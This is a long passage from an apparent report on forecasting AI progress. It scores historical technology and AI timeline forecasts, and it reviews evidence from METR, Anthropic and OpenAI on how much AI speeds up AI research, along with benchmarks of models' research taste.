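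Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the cause of the acceleration, arguing that some of it may come from more compute for experiments. METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration, but did not rule out experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In a model by AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, experimental compute at twice its trend level would make progress 1.24 times as fast, with no change in what AI contributes. If experimental compute explains more of the acceleration, the feedback loop must be weaker, and future progress depends more on whether Anthropic can keep adding chips.

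Tadepalli also objects to using the same evidence for later milestones. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, so it contains no evidence against the view that AI will struggle in fields where data are slow to collect.

Zvi agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Naam rejects the claim of rapid acceleration. Inside OpenAI, the length of research tasks that AI could complete with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the original scenario implied. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures measure different things at different companies, so both could be accurate, but a forecaster who starts from OpenAI's would expect later dates.

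### Conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration

The feedback loop becomes an explosion only if each round of progress makes the next one faster. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) derives two conditions for this, holding the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed. Capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, has to grow fast enough that the tasks left to people don't limit overall progress. Efficiency, the amount of research that AI does per unit of compute, also has to grow fast enough, because otherwise the same total supply of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

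Tadepalli tests the efficiency condition by dividing the yearly growth of efficiency (0.92) by the yearly growth of research staff (0.86), both expressed as continuous rates. Any ratio above 1 sustains the acceleration, so the condition barely holds at 1.07. The capability condition holds comfortably, with a ratio of 3.45. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published estimates, both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations. This figure reflects how unsettled the evidence is and is not meant as the probability of an explosion.

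Nearly half of the uncertainty came from the growth rate of efficiency, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The growth rate of METR's time horizon contributed almost nothing to the uncertainty, so measuring it more precisely would do little to settle whether an explosion will occur, at least in this model, which leaves out limits on training and experimental compute.

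Tadepalli took one input from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy. This input is an elasticity that measures how far more work on some research tasks can make up for too little on others. Its value in GATE is 0.61, and 0 would mean no substitution. At 0, the ratio for capability would fall to about 1.35 and still pass, so the choice of value matters little here.

GATE's date for artificial general intelligence depends heavily on its estimate of the training compute that human-level AI would need, which is based on comparisons with the human brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, GATE's median settings give 2034. Forecasts from this type of model also depend on how fast compute and algorithms are assumed to improve. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier example, originally gave 2040, but both improved faster than Davidson had assumed,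 and with updated figures it gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Whether causal models narrow the range

So far, modelling the causes has not made the dates more precise. In December 2025, after building the new model, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance of an automated coder by mid-2027 and a 90 percent chance by 2085. Moss's intervals for a one-month horizon were 14 to 20 months wide for the three curves that reached it. They were narrower partly because each assumed a particular curve shape, while the causal model is meant to account for uncertainty about the shape.

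Agreement between methods can also make a forecast look more precise than it is. In August 2026 Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for an automated coder, and became slightly more confident. But Kokotajlo had chosen the settings for all three, and each fed into the same model of AI research. The authors say in the update that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. By November they had moved their forecast for the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, about a year earlier.

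More data may not narrow the range either. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it expected another year of results to reduce its uncertainty on average. But evidence for later dates could widen the range, because compute and staff grow more slowly in later years, so a delay spreads the possible dates over more years.

Causal models are more useful for identifying which disagreements matter. Whitfill and colleagues and the AI Futures Project can disagree about when AI will reach a one-month horizon, even with the same horizon data, because they disagree about whether AI labour can replace experiments. A slowdown in compute growth would help to settle this. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, horizon growth would slow in the same proportion, but it would slow by less if AI labour has become a major input.

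## What people predicted and what happened

People who build causal models of AI research choose many of the settings by judgment. For more than a century, scientists, officials and futurists have also used judgment to predict when new technologies would arrive. Some of their forecasts are now old enough to score, both on whether the predicted development happened and on whether it happened on time.

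### Technology forecasts scored decades later

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Eight experts rated each forecast for Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), using a five-point scale that ran from a remarkable success through "not yet" to a bizarre mistake. About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average rating of at least "okay", the second-best grade. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

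Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected nearly all the innovations to arrive in time, which would make them hugely overconfident.

About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, against less than half in every other field. Albright attributed this to the steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing and communication already showed in 1967. But other fields had trends too. The economist Kay (1998) points out in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport and pharmacology would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics.

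Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a more favourable result. They examined 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields for accuracy from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Again, forecasts about information technology did better (0.87) than those about physical systems such as weapons and vehicles (0.65).

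A forecast earned full marks if, at any time up to 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had tested a complete working system, put one on sale or used one, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti also checked direction alone and found that 89 percent of the forecasts pointed to areas where research had advanced significantly and investment continued. They did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict.

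Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test for dates. They counted a forecast as correct only if the event occurred within 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Of the 310 forecasts they could verify, 38 to 39 percent of those looking up to ten years ahead passed, compared with 14 percent of those looking further. Accuracy fell even though the test allowed larger errors for more distant dates.

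Much of the difference between 76 percent and 14 percent probably comes from how the two studies defined success. If a forecaster in 1995 predicted a technology for 2020 and it arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure.

Fye and colleagues also found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods, such as trend lines, were better at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to be too early as too late. The research team later extended the work to 1,055 forecasts, and New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that numerical trends again beat opinion.

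A third study by the team, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), covered 423 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, including some about population, energy and the economy. As before, trend analysis beat expert opinion, and errors were early as often as late.

Muehlhauser, who commissioned that study, was not convinced by its comparison with random guessing. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concludes that it is hard to learn much from old forecasts because forecasters rarely stated their confidence and often used vague terms. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the internet met that description depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

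### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have a poor record. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 dated predictions made since 1950. Experts often disagreed by 50 years or more. The most common answer, given by 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts, was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern.

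Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly at this task. People develop good judgment when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody gets that feedback about a machine that has never existed. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that comes from "grind", meaning sustained work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Progress from grind is fairly predictable, and their example is Moore's law. Their example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century mathematics problem, because mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem.

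In a 1973 survey by Donald Michie, most respondents expected human-level AI to take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a reanalysis of Armstrong and Sotala's data, found that people who make public predictions give earlier dates than similar people do in surveys.

Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. In October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard.

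### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid relying on people who volunteer a prediction. The largest series asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first survey, which had 352 respondents in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the autumn 2023 survey, which had 2,778. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance.

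| Survey | Machines better at every task | Machines able to take over every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. Grace and colleagues also widened the survey from two conferences to six publication venues, but this seemed to make little difference.

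In the year between the two surveys, the researchers' forecasts for specific tasks changed much less than their forecast for the distant goal. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of them.

Some of those steps have come much sooner than they expected. In 2023, the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was found with AI in November 2026.

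The wording of the question changed the answers more than the events of 2023 did. The predicted date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task, although a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Respondents may have imagined more physical work for occupations, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were asked to ignore adoption.

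A second difference came from how the question was asked. The survey gave half of the respondents a probability, such as 50 percent, and asked for the year in which it would be reached. It gave the other half a number of years and asked for the probability. The first group's answers gave machines a 50 percent chance of doing every task within 17 years, and the second group's gave them the same chance within 34 years. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two.

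The shift towards earlier dates does not depend on one wording, since even the second group's figure of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. The surveys show that researchers came to expect faster progress, but 2047 is not a reliable date for planning.

Survey reports can also misstate the question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. It asked experts what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario for AI progress as the closest match to reality in 2030. *Introducing LEAP* described the average answer, 23 percent, as the chance that the average expert gave to rapid progress by 2030. The institute corrected the report after readers objected.

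### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Benchmark forecasts are easier to score because they specify a test and a date. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for domain experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Both groups correctly expected scores to rise but thought the gains would take longer.

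A later group of forecasters did better. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly followers of its newsletter and social media, to predict AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
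| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high, so there was no consistent bias. The largest miss was on Cybench, where some forecasters judged the test to be hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might look dangerous.

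These good one-year forecasts are little help in judging who is right about the distant dates. Half of the forecasters expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030, under the same definition used in the survey of researchers. They scored about as well as those who expected this later. As Epoch AI points out, people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter for human-level AI. Even among the best forecasters, errors went in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo, who came 41st, did well on Cybench but expected too much progress on RE-Bench.

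AI systems now match skilled human forecasters on short-range questions, according to the newsletter Telling the Future (2026), which cites a comparison that the Forecasting Research Institute published in July.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon show how quickly careful forecasts can become outdated. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a later round, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The longest horizon at 80 percent success was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

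The near-term forecast was close to extrapolation, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December requires a doubling time of about seven months. But the experts' median date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030, while superforecasters expected 2028. The experts' two forecasts imply that horizons would take two and a half to three years to double after 2026. If the seven-month trend had continued from Claude Mythos Preview, horizons would have reached 8 hours by about February 2027. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but it would have had to begin almost immediately.

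The panel's dates for artificial general intelligence are later still. To meet its definition, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional at 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

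### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, with a 20 percent chance of a result below about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of one above about 40. Cotra had come third in the AI Digest contest.

In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, half of Cotra's median forecast. Ten months of the year remained, and even at the long-run rate, the doubling needed to reach that median would take about seven months.

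The estimate was very uncertain, so Cotra also looked at individual results. METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra raised the year-end forecast to more than 100 hours.

Part of the reason was that very long tasks may be easier to divide than short ones. One person usually has to fix a software bug from start to finish, but a team can split up a month-long project. If AI agents can divide work as well as human teams do, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to keep working on projects of any size. Time horizons would then grow much faster than the trend. Cotra doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project well enough could itself take two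 months.

By November leading agents had a horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. The January forecast of 24 hours was too low, though the result was at the upper end of Cotra's range. If horizons grew steadily between METR's 16-hour estimate in May and the November result, they passed 24 hours around the start of August, five months before the forecast date. That would count as a miss under the 30 percent rule that Fye and colleagues used, which allows an error of only about three and a half months on a forecast of this length.

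The February revision seems to have gone too far the other way. Growing from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at METR's latest rate, which would put 100 hours in April 2027. These comparisons are rough because METR changed its tasks during the year. The forecaster had expert knowledge, a good record and a regular trend to extend, and got the direction right, but still missed by several months within a single year.

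### Revenue, public concern and economic effects

Forecasters in the 2025 contest made larger errors on questions about matters other than ability. The best measure of adoption was the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that, at the high end of what many forecasters expected, would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, and at that pace it would have passed $16 billion about five months before the end of the year.

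The same forecasters who underestimated growth in paid use overestimated growth in public concern. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4 percent, but only about 0.6 percent did.

They also underestimated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for these risks from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Many had correctly doubted that models would develop new threats, but had not expected models to give non-experts so much help with known ones.

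Older records suggest that the effects of a technology are harder to predict than the technology itself. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions it examined had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about technical change, and specialists did no better than others. In Mullins's study, forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. Kay points out that a correct technical forecast can still mislead because people may not want what becomes feasible, as happened with automated grocery stores.

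Few forecasts of AI's wider economic effects have come due, so nobody can yet say whether they tend to be too high or too low. Experts on the institute's panel were asked twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Their average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06. The median expert also expects people with no more than a year of experience to remain a small share of new hires at 15 leading technology companies in 2026, 2030 and 2040. The 2026 forecast comes due at the end of this year.

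## Does AI speed up AI research? Measurements from inside the laboratories

An extrapolated date can be wrong by years if research speeds up, and the most likely cause of a speed-up today is AI itself. Research acceleration is the factor by which using AI speeds up AI progress. At a factor of 2, a company makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

The factor is usually smaller than the gain in each researcher's productivity, because research also needs chips. In a July note for METR (2026), a researcher guessed that overall progress would double once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. If the relation has the same shape at other values, it is roughly

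research acceleration = (researcher speed-up)^0.55

Researchers who were ten times as productive would then improve their models about 3.5 times as fast.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, and records of how much AI the company used. METR also held about 15 interviews.

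METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the pace of progress before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index grew 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had previously reported a factor of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released.

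The estimate also depends on choices that the confidence interval does not cover. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The choice of index also matters. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the upper end.

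METR's overall judgment is therefore less precise than the measurement. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Even if the factor stayed constant, progress that would have taken six years at the old rate would take two years at a factor of 3 and about four and a half at 1.3.

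A steeper index does not by itself show that AI is doing research. The public index also sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. New training methods nearly doubled the rate of progress with little help from AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the time were still using chatbots to write short pieces of code and copying the results into their files.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

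METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration. If the total acceleration factor is 1.9, AI's contribution is consistent with the factor of 1.7 in the AI Futures Project's forecast. Applying the same 80 percent share to the ends of METR's broader range gives factors of about 1.2 and 2.6.

METR is confident that faster growth of training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also considered a wave of hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, among other explanations. Any of these could have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted.

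Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls, those using its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate from a few months earlier. By the formula above, that would make progress nearly four times as fast, about twice what METR measured. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains differ from company-wide gains. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

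Counts of code are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. But the July note points out that AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job, and that some of it is work nobody would have bothered to do by hand. A researcher who writes such code 20 times as fast gains little if it is only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as ordinary code.

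Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing the causes would show competitors how to speed up too.

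The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation for the acceleration. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that they found faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. Naam adds that Anthropic started behind its competitors, and that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier.

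Ryan Greenblatt estimates that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast. If every further doubling had the same effect, experimental compute would have to reach about eight times its trend level to produce the whole 1.9-fold acceleration, but only 1.7 times to account for the fifth of it that METR does not attribute to AI. The public does not know how much compute Anthropic uses for experiments, so it cannot tell how much of the acceleration spending explains.

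The two accounts also overlap. When a company spends more on running agents, an economist may count the money as an input, while METR counts the agents' work as AI's contribution.

Even with internal data, people disagree about when AI research reaches a defined level of acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause. In early November the company told prospective investors that it might reach the threshold imminently. Cotra, who did not work on METR's study, thinks Anthropic has already passed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

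METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

### What OpenAI's agents complete

OpenAI has published more detail about the work, based on records of tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents. Overall success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, but results differed greatly between kinds of work. The table combines results from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks.

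| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run models for users | 25% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. Success rates differ so much between tasks that this could change the average. If researchers moved a tenth of their tasks from the last row to the first, overall success would rise by more than five percentage points even if the agents hadn't improved. But they would have to move more than two fifths of their tasks to produce the whole rise from 23 to 46 percent, so a change in tasks probably doesn't explain all of it.

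The use of agents has grown much faster than their success rate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in June agents did fewer hours of work than people, but by OpenAI's September report they were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. In October, agents did 5.7 workdays of work a day for each researcher, and the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work daily at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

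Progress in the models does not show a similar jump. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. By Naam's rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the horizon doubles every 3.7 months at OpenAI's rate and every 4.3 months at Epoch AI's. OpenAI's rate is about 17 percent higher, far less than the near-doubling at Anthropic. However, the two rates come from different versions of the index and cover different periods, so their ratio does not measure how much research has accelerated at OpenAI.

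OpenAI also asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team or 30 percent of their team's compute. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Under the formula for research acceleration, that means progress is about 1.3 times as fast. This question is hypothetical too, but it has people compare agents with colleagues and compute, whose value they know, and the result is far below the factor of 12 from Anthropic's polls.

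People still supplied most of the ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. Researchers on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although models helped carry them out. Researchers on the first stage of training had developed some solutions together with agents, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas.

### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

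Naam uses these logs to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, which published similar data with its Gemini Argon model. The models' scores on the capability index imply horizons of about nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

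The figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted it for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible and for faults in the agents' tools. If a tenth of requests were impossible for anyone, for example, an agent that succeeded at 80 percent of the rest would have a success rate of only 72 percent in the logs. The adjustment requires a guess about how many such requests there were, but Naam says that none of the overall conclusions change much.

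The benchmark side is also an estimate, because Naam converted index scores into horizons with the five-point rule. A five-point error in a model's score would halve or double the gap.

The human times in the two measures also come from different groups of people. METR times skilled people who have never seen the project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code and experiments. Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast as one of METR's testers. Even a tenfold correction, the upper limit, would only reduce the gaps to about 3.3 and 4.1.

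Other differences are harder to correct for. METR's tasks are clearly specified, but researchers give agents whatever work needs doing, perhaps with incomplete instructions. Researchers also learn what agents are good at. They may withhold tasks they expect agents to fail, which raises the measured success rate, or give better agents harder tasks, which lowers it.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real work followed the benchmark with a constant lag, it would reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months at METR's latest doubling rate, or almost three years at its original one. Naam argues that the lag is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon has lengthened slowly since June.

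Whether the logs show fast or slow progress depends on the success rate. METR's logistic formula can be fitted to OpenAI's results for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range. It gives these horizons:

| Month in 2026 | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

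The time horizon at 50 percent success doubled about every five months, in line with the benchmarks, while the horizon at 80 percent hardly changed. Agents improved a great deal on long tasks, where they had mostly failed, but the curve of success rate against task length became flatter, so they could still fail at many short tasks. The 80 percent figures are less reliable because they extrapolate the curve to tasks well under two hours, and their agreement with Naam's adjusted estimate is partly luck.

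The 80 percent horizon is probably more relevant to a researcher who has to check and repair every failure. TechRadar reports that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. Someone who can start ten attempts and easily recognise a good one benefits from the faster trend.

### Trials with software developers

Logs record what agents finish, but not how long their users would have taken without them. METR tried to measure this in a 2025 randomised trial that let experienced open-source developers use AI on some tasks but not others. Random assignment kept developers from saving AI for the tasks that suit it, which would have made the tools look better than they are.

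These developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with the AI tools of early 2025, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*.

That result is now out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models appeared to speed developers up materially. But some developers refused to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the measured one, which would be the case if people were least willing to give up AI where it helped them most. It no longer considers this kind of trial reliable.

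The effect reversed direction within about a year, and the same change made its size harder to measure. Even a perfect trial of this kind would show only how fast people complete an already chosen task. Estimating how much AI speeds up research from that result would also require an estimate of how much a shortage of compute slows the work.

### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models on deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a part of research that lies between choosing a problem and writing code. The benchmark contains eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries out the experiments using up to 40 hours of computing time on a single chip.

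Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and gave them the same coding agent and the same budget. They compared each model with the best expert attempt:

compute multiplier = expert's compute / model's compute, at the same score

If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

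Leading models' multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. A tenfold improvement takes four years at the earlier rate and ten months at the later one. The models' final scores, relative to the expert's and ignoring compute, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

Both trends can be right because, in many experiments, the last small gains in score take most of the compute. A model that ends slightly above the expert may have passed the expert's final score very early, which gives it a large multiplier for a small improvement. The multiplier is more useful to a company that is short of chips, while the final score is closer to what a user would notice.

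Forecasts are sensitive to this choice. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability that better research taste alone would make progress keep accelerating rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts, because real research uses far more chips and seldom gives such quick and clear feedback.

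They tested the effect of feedback by hiding the scoring method from two models on four of the problems. Both models' multipliers fell by about half, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. Because the drop was also similar for both models, the test gave no evidence that progress is slower when feedback is poor.

Models also lagged behind the best experts in judging whether a result was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Models are getting better at predicting the results of experiments, which would let them skip some. But on the current trend, they would not close 90 percent of the gap to the best possible predictions until October 2030.

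None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, and none of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the stronger solutions combined known methods. The experts' solutions contained no new components either, so problems of this size are probably a poor test of invention. The results do show that models can overtake experts in efficiency without inventing anything.

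### Choosing what to research

TasteVal starts after someone has chosen a problem to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, came closer to testing that choice by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other people and 50 percent for guessing. The test measures only agreement with experts' preferences, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed.

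Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still far worse than them at choosing goals. OpenAI staff still rarely used agents for high-level planning in August.

OpenAI's employees also think they are better than AI at picking promising research directions, though one doubted this would last. No study has yet measured AI's ability to do this across enough models to estimate a doubling time.

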